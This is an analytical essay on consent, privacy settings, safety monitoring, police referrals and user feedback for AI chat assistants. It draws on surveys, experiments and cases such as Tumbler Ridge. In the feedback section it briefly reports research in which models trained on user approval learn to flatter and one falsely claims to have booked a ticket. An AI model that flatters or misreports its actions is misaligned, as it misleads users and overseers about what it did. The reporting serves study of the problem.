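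Counting topics would still miss people who ask a safer version of their question. A classifier could also measure how often people who ask about debt mention gambling, or how often people who describe symptoms give their age. If these shares fell after the news while the number of questions stayed the same, people would be revealing less in their questions.

Donated histories could provide a rough version of this, since they run from each person's first chat to the day of the export. But Zaman and Hoque's collection is probably too small. It contains about 3,100 conversations on stigmatised matters, or around 80 a month if spread evenly since ChatGPT's launch. A 5 per cent fall would remove four a month, but the monthly count would typically vary by about nine through chance alone. The people most frightened by the news may also have closed their accounts, leaving no history to donate.

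## Consent, settings and permissions

People who open an account with an assistant usually click to accept the provider's terms. The terms let the provider keep their conversations, have staff read some of them and, in most cases, train models on them unless the user objects. The click may not matter much legally, since European law, for example, sometimes lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" in doing so. Even if these uses are legal, users may not have really agreed to them.

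### What informed consent requires

The standard of informed consent comes from medicine and research on people. The Belmont Report, which a US government commission published in 1979, lists information, comprehension and voluntariness as its three elements. For an assistant, this means the provider has to disclose what it will do with a conversation, and the user has to understand this and agree without undue pressure. The user also has to be able to refuse effectively without giving up too much.

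Providers disclose a good deal, but they spread it over many pages. King and colleagues had to read 28 documents to cover six companies. Even the full set of documents leaves things out. Jennifer King, who led that study, says in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that outsiders don't really know what data companies remove before training or how they clean the rest.

Consent probably fails most often because users don't understand what they are agreeing to. Many regular users don't know that providers can train on their chats, and some believe that health privacy law protects what they say.

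Voluntariness is less of a problem. Someone who has to wait four months for a therapist may feel they have no alternative to ChatGPT, but need alone doesn't usually invalidate consent. A person with appendicitis badly needs an operation and can still consent to it. Pressure from an employer is more serious, because an employee who refuses to use the firm's assistant may fear losing their job.

Whether users have a real choice depends on the provider and on what their data is used for. ChatGPT users can refuse to have their chats used for training and still keep their chat history, while Gemini users who refuse lose theirs. Users of either service must accept that staff may read their chats for safety reasons. The same person may therefore have validly agreed to saved memory, never heard about training, and had no say over safety reviews.

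### Consent given under a false belief

Suppose the woman who owes £9,000 tells an assistant about her gambling because she believes it forgets everything when she closes the window. She agreed to a conversation that would leave no record, but the provider kept one. On the simplest view, she did not consent to the record.

But everyone has some false beliefs about the services they use, so this view would invalidate almost all consent. One reply is that people need to know the consequences of what they agree to, not how it works. Patients consent to a general anaesthetic without knowing how it acts on the brain, which scientists still don't fully understand. They need to know that they will be unconscious and should feel no pain, and that there is a small risk of serious harm. Similarly, the woman with the debt needs to know who might read her message, how long the provider will keep it,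 and whether she can withdraw it.

This reply seems largely right, and it helps to separate harmless folk theories from harmful ones. Someone who thinks ChatGPT remembers their job because OpenAI retrained the model holds a harmless one, since they are wrong about the mechanism but right that the fact may come up again. The belief that deleting a chat also removes what a model has learned from it is harmful because it is wrong about what deletion does.

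A mistake about a consequence matters only if the person would have chosen differently without it. The direction of the mistake also matters. A man who wrongly believes that assistants repeat secrets to strangers, and confides in one anyway, has accepted more risk than he is taking, so the mistake does little to undermine his consent. If the same belief keeps him silent, he goes without help for no good reason. Consent procedures do much less to prevent mistaken refusals like this than to prevent mistaken agreement.

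The weakness of this reply is that nobody can list all the consequences in advance. Before 2025, an honest summary for ChatGPT users would have included the fact that OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. Then a court ordered the company to keep them. Users could have foreseen that a court might demand the chats if they knew OpenAI held copies on its own servers, but not if they knew only the 30-day rule. So people do need to know a little about the mechanism, namely where the copies are and who controls them.

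### What people accept when the terms are clear

In *Understanding People’s Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg tested which parts of a short, plain description of what will happen to people's words put them off. Each of 157 US adults read 12 invitations to imaginary studies in which they would talk to a language model, and said whether they would take part. The invitations varied in seven ways, which gave 864 possible versions. On average, people said yes to 61.4 per cent of the invitations they read.

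| Feature | Versions | Effect on willingness to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Linked to name and email address; partly anonymous; fully anonymous | By far the largest effect, with each step towards anonymity making people more willing |
| Topic | Medical advice; film recommendations | More willing for films |
| Later uses of the data | No further consent; notice; notice with an opt-out; notice with an opt-in | Less willing without notice, with no detectable difference between the other three |
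| Storage | 2 months; 4 years; indefinitely | Less willing for indefinite storage than for 2 months |
| Training use | None; to improve accuracy; to personalise replies | More willing for personalisation than for none |
| Access | The same researchers; other researchers and companies too | No detectable effect overall |
| Who runs the model | A US government science agency; OpenAI | No detectable effect overall |

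The paper's abstract lists wider access among the things that lowered willingness to take part, but wider access had this effect only when the data could identify people. When the data were fully anonymous, people were more willing if outsiders would also have access. Perhaps they liked their answers being useful to more people, as long as nobody could connect the answers to them.

The result on training offers providers limited reassurance, because the invitations described only the benefits of training, such as replies that suit the person's needs, and did not mention that a model can sometimes reproduce material it was trained on. The participants also regularly took part in paid online research, and were deciding whether to join a study, not whether to confide in an assistant. Still, the finding agrees with the British survey in which training worried people less than any other scenario.

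Anonymity mattered much more here than in the survey by Tran and colleagues. The wording may explain the difference, since the least private invitations here said that the conversation would be linked to the person's name and email address. But the most popular invitations promised that nobody could trace a conversation back to the participant, which Alzughbi and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to guarantee. Someone who consents because of that promise may be relying on anonymity that researchers can't provide.

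People cared about being told of new uses, but seemed to care less about being able to veto them. Telling them detectably affected their willingness only when data was stored indefinitely, as saved chats in ChatGPT are by default.

The participants also knew more about AI than about what happens to their data. On average, they correctly answered 6.68 of eight true-or-false questions about AI, but 48.4 per cent said they were not familiar with the privacy policies of language models. Teaching people how AI works may therefore do little to make their consent better informed.

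### A warning at the moment of sending

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) tried giving people information just as they were about to disclose something. They built a copy of ChatGPT's interface and had ten computer science students use it in two video sessions, one to four days apart, for tasks such as sorting emails and searching a car lease. The researchers had planted names, addresses and social security numbers in the material and encouraged the students to treat it as real, but did not tell them that the study was about privacy.

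In the second session, a panel opened beside the chat whenever a student tried to send a message containing one of six kinds of identifier. The student could remove the identifier, replace it with a fake one or, for addresses and dates of birth, make it vaguer. The panel also had shortcuts to ChatGPT's training opt-out and memory switch. Students could ignore the panel and send the message unchanged.

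Without the panel, eight of the ten participants showed no sign of thinking about privacy. Another left out some details for a while and then stopped bothering, and the last hardly used the chatbot. Nobody looked for the privacy settings, which were in the same place as in ChatGPT.

With the panel, eight students noticed the two settings and five used at least one. Four opted out of training, two turned off memory, and one of them did both. Nine students tried to send identifiers. Three of these anonymized all the flagged items, five changed some of them, and one sent everything unchanged.

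The panel always came second, so practice could explain part of the difference. But four students started removing details by hand only after seeing the panel, which suggests the panel prompted them to. A study of ten computing students working with invented data can't show how many ordinary users would react this way, or whether they would still read the panel after seeing it 50 times.

Most of the students asked themselves whether the chatbot needed a detail for the task. One saw that the panel had flagged dates of birth, reread the question about the car lease, and removed the dates because they didn't matter to it. This is fairly close to what informed consent is supposed to achieve. In an earlier experiment, cookie notices made people hold back, but these students generally carried on with the task and left out what it didn't require. With a similar panel, the woman with the debt could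 remove her name and keep the mention of gambling, which the advice depends on.

But students also relied on the panel too much. The researchers had deliberately made it ignore health and financial details. Four students noticed some of these, such as a bank account number, or realised that the panel might have missed something, but did nothing. Only one went looking for what the panel had missed. Another was surprised to learn that an address or date of birth was important, but concluded, "I guess it is." People who let software decide what counts as sensitive may assume that "gambling" is safe to send because there is no warning next to it.

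The wording of a setting can also undo the benefit of showing it to people. Nezhad and colleagues note that ChatGPT's explanation of its training setting stresses the benefits of leaving it on and does not immediately mention any risk to privacy. One student said she would opt out, but left training on after reading the explanation.

Another student turned off training and memory and then stopped removing identifiers, because he trusted the company's promise not to train on his data. He may have been right to trust it, but neither setting removes the provider's logs. He also hadn't expected the chatbot to forget earlier messages in the same conversation. This was a quirk of the copy, which treated memory as the last seven messages, but it shows how little people can tell from the word "memory" about what a switch will do.

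### Leaving a setting alone

Leaving training on or turning memory on is a decision about everything a person will tell an assistant from then on, including things that haven't happened yet, whereas telling it about their gambling is a decision about one fact. People can be careful with every sentence and never open the settings, or opt out of everything and then tell the assistant all about their marriage.

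Few people seem to change the defaults. Only 7 per cent of Malki and colleagues' participants had opted out of training, so most of the 26 per cent who were more than slightly concerned about training had left the setting on. Since most participants did not know they could opt out, leaving the setting on is poor evidence that they agreed to training.

Defaults also influence people who know they have a choice. In a 2003 experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, 42 per cent of people agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt in and 82 per cent when they had to opt out. When they had to choose with no default, 79 per cent agreed, so the opt-out default came close to what people wanted. A provider could test whether this is also true of training by making a random group of new users choose between two buttons, neither selected in advance. If most agreed to training, the default would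 be fairly harmless. Four in ten of the students opted out once they saw the setting, which suggests that a sizeable minority might refuse, though the sample is tiny.

People may leave memory on because it is convenient, whatever they think of the company. Seven of the ten students saw benefits in it, such as better replies and not having to repeat instructions. A ChatGPT user who opts out of training would notice no difference, but one who turns off memory has to explain their situation again each time.

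Some services keep temporary chats out of memory and training, according to Axios, so people can decide for each conversation whether to allow those uses. This suits people who worry about only a few subjects, but not those who drift into these subjects during an ordinary chat without noticing.

Meta has begun to offer an "Incognito Chat", in which its servers are supposed to process a question only to answer it and to store nothing. Apple describes its system for demanding requests similarly. If the companies' descriptions are accurate, users of these systems who believe that their chats vanish are right, so they have less to understand before they can give valid consent. The disadvantage is that later replies can draw on less of a person's history.

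Other features may encourage false beliefs. In October 2026, OpenAI began letting people with business and university accounts lock individual chats. A locked chat disappears from the regular history and needs a PIN to open, but the *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) explain that it stays in the logs available through OpenAI's Compliance Platform. An employee who locks a chat about looking for another job has hidden it from a colleague who borrows their laptop, but not necessarily from their employer. OpenAI discloses this, but people who see the word "locked" may not think to check.

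### Requests for access beyond the chat

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced Computer History, a ChatGPT feature for Mac that builds a searchable timeline of a person's activity in other apps and on websites. It is off by default, and users choose which apps and sites it covers, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle*. *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in workplaces, an administrator must allow the feature before employees can turn it on. The earlier version, Chronicle, took screenshots. Computer History records clicks, keystrokes and switches between apps, and stores its memory files unencrypted, according to *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* (Constantin, 2026). It is not available in the UK or the European Economic Area.

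Computer History meets the choice requirement of informed consent better than training does, because it records nothing until the user turns it on. The requirement of understanding is harder to meet. People can reread a message before they send it, but when they turn on Computer History, they agree to a record of things they haven't done yet. A record of keystrokes could even include a sentence they typed and then deleted. The files are also unencrypted, so anyone with access to them can read them. If they are on a family computer, the woman with the debt may have more reason to fear that her husband will read them than that OpenAI's staff will.

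Permissions can also combine in ways people don't expect. According to OpenAI's *Chronicle* page, the company could use relevant Chronicle memories to improve its models if the user's ChatGPT settings allowed it. Turning on Chronicle would therefore have widened what the training setting covered, even for someone who had never touched that setting. If Computer History follows the same rule, a default that once applied to chats about recipes could now apply to notes on what someone does at work all day.

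In July 2026 Google said it would train its AI systems on photos and other material that people upload through Search, unless they opt out. Someone who photographs a rash to find out what it is may not think of this as using an AI assistant, and so may have no reason to look for the opt-out setting.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, told Axios that the more information a system has about someone, the easier it is to ask for more private details in a way that feels natural. This is a prediction, though Kaneko and colleagues' simulated users did reveal more when the assistant referred to information it already had about them. If Bogen is right, people may agree to a series of small requests that together give a company access they would have refused if asked for it all at once.

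### A dispute over unpublished research

Scientists also tell assistants about unpublished work, and may later struggle to find out whether anyone else benefited from it. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company compared the system's layout to that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. About 950 copies of Claude had searched DNA databases "with only high-level direction from our scientists", according to the announcement, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026).

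Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that he did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them, according to a New York Times story that also appeared in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

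If Anthropic's statement is correct, the team's chats could not have led to the discovery by either of the two most obvious routes, and the two groups probably found the same enzymes independently. This is quite plausible, because scientists who search similar DNA data for similar patterns will sometimes find the same thing. But a leak and a coincidence would look the same to the team in Copenhagen.

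The part about training is also hard to interpret. Since 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms have let it train on the chats of users who leave the setting on. The company may have meant the particular model that did the search, or these researchers' own conversations. The difference matters to a scientist deciding what to type, because under the first reading the assurance may not cover the next model, and under the second it may not cover people with other accounts or settings.

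The Copenhagen team can check what kind of account they used and whether they had opted out, but only Anthropic can check what went into its training data and which employees opened a given conversation. Scientists who use an assistant therefore have to take the company's word on the facts that matter most, however well they understand the technology.

The usual privacy protections don't help much here either. Removing names from chats can protect patients, but it leaves a scientist's idea intact and may make it harder to establish who had it first. The company's business can also change. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic formed its biology group in spring 2026 and didn't confirm that it ran a laboratory until that September. A biologist who started using Claude in 2025 would have considered the risks of sharing results with a software company, but had no particular reason to consider sharing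 them with a competitor.

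## Safety monitoring, police referral and candour

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he wants to hurt his former business partner. He may be venting, writing a crime novel or planning an attack. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software scans users' messages and behaviour for signs of harm. If it flags the man's chat, trained staff read it along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in his earlier use. They can dismiss the flag, send the case for a deeper investigation, or ban him, and he can appeal against a ban. If OpenAI concludes that he poses an imminent and credible risk to someone else, it notifies the police.

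OpenAI needs the staff because serious attacks are so rare that even very good software would mostly flag harmless people. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Suppose 900 of them were planning an attack, and the software caught 90 per cent of these and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of everyone else. It would correctly flag 810 people and wrongly flag about 90,000, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

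### Danger to others and danger to oneself

The table summarises OpenAI's rules, mostly from the April 2026 document. The row on deactivated accounts comes from *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), and the last row comes from OpenAI's policy on government requests, which has applied since 1 January (OpenAI, 2026).

| Situation | What OpenAI does |
|---|---|
| A user may attack someone | Can ban the user, and notifies the police if the risk is imminent and credible |
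| A user may be suicidal | Offers crisis lines and encourages the user to contact a professional or someone they trust |
| A teenager whose account is linked to a parent's seems acutely distressed | May notify the parent after human review, without showing them the conversation |
| OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence | Alerts the parent, if the accounts are linked |
| The police ask for a user's data | Discloses it if they have valid legal process, or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury |

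In 2025 OpenAI said that, to protect users' privacy, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, as CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* and TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* report. The April 2026 rules also mention the police only for harm to others. But if the police ask about a missing person who may be suicidal, the emergency exception could apply.

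There is also a practical reason for the difference. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is over a million people and more than any police force could sensibly visit.

Anthropic described a similar approach to self-harm in December 2025. A classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) scans active conversations with Claude for signs of suicidal thoughts. If it finds them, a banner points the user to sources of human help. As with OpenAI and Google, users who opt out of training are still subject to Anthropic's safety review.

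### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada, before killing herself. These police figures come from Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June and had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI on 26 February. Software had detected the account, and staff then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it. They banned it but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral at the time.

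The letter said that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone may be dangerous without ever telling ChatGPT the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account. O'Leary dated the work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months ago", so the new criteria may have existed before the killings. They could have helped only if someone had rechecked accounts that OpenAI had already banned, which the letter doesn't mention.

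The ban also failed to keep her off ChatGPT, because she used a second account. OpenAI discovered that account only after her name became public. O'Leary promised that the company would get better at detecting people who return after a ban, regularly check the thresholds its software uses, and give the Canadian police a direct point of contact.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California that September. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the province's allegation that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and that its leaders refused. No court has tested this allegation. O'Leary gave the company's conclusion in the letter but didn't say whether anyone disagreed with it, so the letter doesn't settle whether the allegation is true.

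The province also says one telephone call could have prevented the killings. It might have, since the police would have had about eight months to act, but what they could have done would have depended partly on what the chats contained. OpenAI refused to give the province the records. Some alleged exchanges have since become public, including one about the effect of a shotgun in a classroom, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). If that exchange is genuine and predates the ban, it is hard to see why OpenAI thought a ban was enough.

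*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say how many referrals led to an arrest. With 900 million weekly users, 200 referrals is about one for every 4.5 million people. OpenAI staff are much more likely to read a user's flagged chat than to report it to the police, though the company has not published how often staff read flagged chats.

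OpenAI says its referrals are disrupting violent plots, and linked to two news stories as evidence. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and is still required to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life or jailed a man for something he would never have done. ChatGPT's replies could help determine which, because they would show whether it had encouraged him or treated the conversation as fiction.

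### The case for a wider duty

A provider may be the only one who knows that a person is planning an attack, and if it stays silent, other people suffer the harm. It also sets its own threshold for reporting users to the police and can change it at any time. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for a legal duty of care to replace voluntary commitments.

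Most of the new US state laws concern crisis support rather than the police. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Hanson counts nearly a dozen states that require companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and direct users to help such as the 988 crisis line. Several let individuals sue, and none sets a specific threshold for ending a conversation.

Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would impose a duty to act responsibly and require crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). Department of Justice Canada's legal review, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists free expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill as a whole may affect.

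A legal duty to detect users at risk is limited by how well chatbots can detect them. Hanson describes a test in which someone told a chatbot that they had been wondering about death, though not about how or when it would happen. It took this as a philosophical remark and offered no crisis resources. Language models do better when people state their intentions outright, so the law may work best for people who are already asking for help.

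Looking harder for hidden signs also raises a privacy problem. A company has to infer a person's mental state from indirect evidence, and Hanson points out that states such as Washington treat these inferences as protected health data. The law can also lead companies to report too much. If a company can lose a lawsuit for staying silent but faces no penalty for a needless referral, it has a strong incentive to report doubtful cases.

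### Whether people would stop talking

In their opinion piece *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Miers and Yeh argue that widening chatbot companies' legal duties could make suicidal people less safe. They say some people avoid 988 because they fear the police will come, even though the service treats this as a last resort. A company afraid of lawsuits might cut off a distressed user or keep repeating a helpline number the user already knows. The user might then say nothing, or go somewhere with less oversight. Their evidence on fear of intervention comes from crisis lines and therapy.

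The trade-off is easier to see with a little arithmetic. The share of serious harm that monitoring prevents is roughly

*q* × *d* × *e*,

where *q* is the share of dangerous or suicidal people who reveal the danger to an assistant, *d* is the share of these whom the provider detects and acts on, and *e* is the share of those cases in which acting prevents the harm. Suppose a wider duty raises *d* from 40 to 50 per cent. It prevents more harm only if *q* falls by less than a fifth. Even this leaves out people who would have felt better after talking to the assistant, with no need for anyone to intervene.

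A fall of a fifth would be far larger than the chilling effects researchers have measured in the general public's searches and personal questions. But in the interviews about reproductive health, most of the women and non-binary people in states with abortion bans avoided asking about abortion, mainly because of the legal risk. Someone who might be reported for what they type is probably more like these interviewees than like a typical internet user.

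The closest comparison may be with therapists. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states that had introduced, at different times, a legal duty for therapists to warn potential victims. He estimated that mandatory duties *increased* homicides by 5 per cent, perhaps because patients avoided treatment or therapists avoided the subject. I would not put much weight on the exact figure, because many other things affect a state's murder rate. The comparison is also imperfect because a therapist can offer treatment that ChatGPT can't. The study is still a useful warning that a duty to report can backfire.

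The Tumbler Ridge case is slight evidence to the contrary. Van Rootselaar knew that OpenAI had banned her but opened another account. Monitoring therefore did not drive at least one dangerous person away from ChatGPT, though she may have been more careful about what she wrote there.

| Step in the argument | Evidence about assistants | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous people reveal their plans | The Canadian and Brazilian cases, both disputed in part | Threats that patients make to therapists |
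| Reporting them prevents harm | Individual cases, with nothing to compare them with | Little that carries over directly |
| Fear of the authorities makes people say less | Interviews about reproductive health | Experiments and records of searches |
| Suicidal or violent people are among those who fall silent | No direct test | Crisis lines and therapy |
| More people come to harm as a result | No direct test | Edwards's study of homicides |

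People's fear depends on what they believe the rules are. Someone with suicidal thoughts who sees a headline about 200 police referrals may not know that the referrals concern danger to others, and could stay silent because of a rule that doesn't apply to them. OpenAI could therefore reduce *q* without changing how it treats suicidal users, or raise it by explaining more clearly that it handles danger to others differently.

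### Ways to ease the conflict

Some monitoring doesn't require anyone to identify a user. In 2024 Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described Clio, a system in which a language model summarises conversations, leaving out identifying details, and groups similar ones together. Staff see only groups that include enough different people. In a test on invented conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. A system like this could show that many people with eating disorders are getting bad advice on fasting, but it isn't suited to finding one person who is planning a shooting. Software still has to process every chat, and it is unknown whether users would find this kind of monitoring reassuring.

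A provider could also publish a narrow threshold for calling the police and keep to it. "Imminent and credible" is fairly narrow. The flexible criteria OpenAI adopted make it harder for users to predict what will count, but they would also have caught the Tumbler Ridge account. I think the better compromise is to keep some flexibility and publish much more about the results, such as how many chats staff read and how often the police found no real threat. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans.

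Telling users about the threshold might frighten them, as cookie notices did in an earlier experiment, or reassure them. The best evidence I know of comes from medicine. In 1997 Carol Ford and colleagues had 562 Californian teenagers listen to a recording of a doctor's appointment. Of those who heard the doctor promise confidentiality, 46.5 per cent were willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39 per cent of those who heard no promise. When the doctor mentioned exceptions to confidentiality, 62 per cent were willing to come back, compared with 72 per cent when the promise was unconditional. Honest notice therefore made teenagers less willing to return, at least when they were imagining a visit. A provider could run a similar experiment with different notices about police referral.

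Other measures give users a warning or a choice before the police become involved. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone fixates on violence, and that it might pause the account if this kept happening. OpenAI has also announced a feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact for it to notify when they may need support. A suicidal person may be more willing to talk if they know the alert would go to their sister, although someone whose family is part of the problem may have nobody to name.

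### What monitoring misses about the models

Developers and researchers also read conversations to find out how assistants behave. If people hide what they would otherwise say, the model can look safer than it is. Suppose 1,000 people a day discuss suicidal thoughts with an assistant, 100 of them in severe distress. The assistant responds badly to 10 per cent of the severely distressed people and 1 per cent of the others, which makes 19 bad responses, or 1.9 per cent. If half of the severely distressed people stop confiding in it, there will be 14 bad responses in 950 conversations, or about 1.5 per cent. The rate falls only because fewer severely distressed people are confiding in the assistant.

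*The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI* (Saha, 2025) gives some reason to expect this. In Saha's own research, people who knew that someone was monitoring their social media posted less, showed less emotion or used more "appropriate" language. He also cites the Hawthorne factory experiments, in which workers supposedly became more productive whenever researchers changed the lighting. However, when Steven Levitt and John List reanalysed the original data in 2011, they did not find this pattern, though they did find subtler signs that being watched had some effect.

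Logs of ordinary use may capture fairly natural behaviour now, because people seldom think about the provider while they type. In the hotel-search interviews, all 21 participants left OpenAI out of their picture of ChatGPT. So the logs are useful partly because users don't realise who can read them. Telling people about monitoring more clearly would improve their consent but could make the logs less representative.

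Users have even more reason not to report an assistant's bad behaviour, because a report draws attention to their conversation. If an assistant encouraged the woman with the debt to win back her losses, she could report it only by showing a stranger that she gambles. Someone who reported a model for giving them instructions for a crime would also be reporting themselves. Providers will therefore hear more about wrong dates and broken code than about replies people are ashamed to have asked for. Providers could promise not to ban people for what a report reveals, except when someone is in danger. They could also let users submit only the faulty reply, but "you could still win it back" looks harmless without the earlier messages about gambling.

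## Feedback and training data from people who know they are teaching a model

A provider can't tell from a thumbs-up alone why someone clicked it. The reply may have solved their problem, they may want the assistant to treat other people the same way, or they may have felt it would be rude to click nothing after so much help.

### From a click to a change in the model

Developers have long paid people to compare pairs of replies, then trained models to produce more replies like the preferred ones. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain why developers also want ratings from ordinary users. These ratings are free, reflect the satisfaction that keeps customers, and could help a model suit each person. Users usually rate one reply, not a pair, so Williams and colleagues used a training method designed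 for single ratings. It makes the model more likely to give replies like those people approved of and less likely to give replies like those they disliked. The developer then collects ratings of the new model and repeats the process.

A conversation can provide feedback even if the user never clicks a rating button. If a user writes "no, I meant my salary before tax", a developer can treat the previous answer as a failure.

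Both methods assume that what people click or type shows what they want. This can be wrong even when people are sincere. They may like being agreed with, which is partly why models trained on approval learn to flatter, or they may not know what the assistant did. In one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, a model learned to claim it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed, because the simulated user couldn't see the error.

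People may also change what they click or type because they believe a model will learn from it. The best evidence comes from a bargaining game.

### Giving up money to make an AI fair

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people often reject offers below about 30 per cent of the total.

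Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, gave each participant 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10 to accept or reject. Half supposedly came from an AI and half from another person. In the first experiment, 110 people were training an AI that they expected to meet in a later session, and every round they saw a reminder, a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI". Another 103 people heard nothing about training. Those training the AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3), a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, judging from the test result. The two groups treated fair offers alike.

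The first group may have rejected low offers for their own benefit, since an AI that learned that such offers fail would make them better ones next time. In the second experiment, with about 335 people, researchers therefore told some that only other participants would meet the AI. They rejected about as many unfair offers as people who expected to meet it themselves, and both groups rejected more than people who weren't training anything. TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the work, describes similar results from another version in which nobody in the study would meet the AI.

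*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. Again, people changed their behaviour whether or not they could benefit. Feeling watched might have caused this, so the researchers also tried removing the webcam picture. People still gave up money to make the AI fairer, according to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. This suggests that believing something is learning from one's choices can affect behaviour even without an obvious reminder of being observed, although anyone who knows their choices will train an AI also knows that someone is recording them.

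When participants came back two or three days later, they still rejected unfair offers more often, even though the researchers had told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. The researchers call this a habit, but the first session took only about five minutes, so people may instead have remembered what they did and wanted to be consistent, or not quite believed the new instructions. Either way, a developer can't count on restoring people's ordinary behaviour by announcing that training has stopped.

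The players had little money at stake. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* describes fairness as costing them "a few bucks", but in the 2023 experiments they received only 5 per cent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, or less than a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more at stake. This limitation matters less when applying the result to AI assistants, because users lose no money by clicking thumbs-down.

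The researchers also didn't tell participants how the AI would learn. It could have been learning to make fair offers, or to keep as much money as possible for itself. Participants acted on their own assumptions about how training works, and people with different assumptions might have taught the AI something else.

### Whether people teach on purpose

Kool told WashU that the researchers had not asked players about their motives. The players may not have been thinking about the AI's future, and the experiment may simply have brought out their natural dislike of unfair offers.

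*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three more experiments on this. This time, participants trained an AI to respond to offers that either they or other people would make in a later session. Someone who expected to make those offers and cared only about money should have accepted every low offer in the first session, both to earn more immediately and to train the AI to accept their own low offers later. People still rejected unfair offers, which the researchers take as a sign that they relied more on intuition than on deliberation.

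The result is good evidence that most people weren't calculating how to earn the most, but weaker evidence that they weren't deliberating. Someone can think carefully and decide that an AI should refuse a bad deal, especially if it will deal with other people.

Most people who use AI assistants see at most a consent screen about training, not a reminder beneath every message. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) tested something closer to this. Some participants could decide whether to let their choices train an AI and whether to read about how this would work. Most agreed to the training, and most did not read the information. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who did not know about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, participants spent about as long reading a detailed explanation as a brief one, and their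 behaviour changed about as much.

People chose whether to read, so those who did may already have cared more about fairness. But if the pattern holds for assistants, most users aren't trying to teach the model anything, though a well-informed minority may be. If providers explain training better, more users may try to teach the model.

### Users who plan ahead

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, model a user and a platform as players in a repeated game. The platform first commits to an algorithm. In each round it then proposes something, such as a film, the user responds, and both receive a payoff. The platform has several models of what the user might be like, and it updates the probability of each one using Bayes' rule:

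new probability of a model ∝ old probability × chance of this response if the model were true.

A naive user gives whichever response benefits them most immediately, while a strategic user works out what the platform will eventually infer about them. The strategic user then chooses the pattern of responses that leads to the best long-run recommendations, allowing for the effort of behaving unnaturally.

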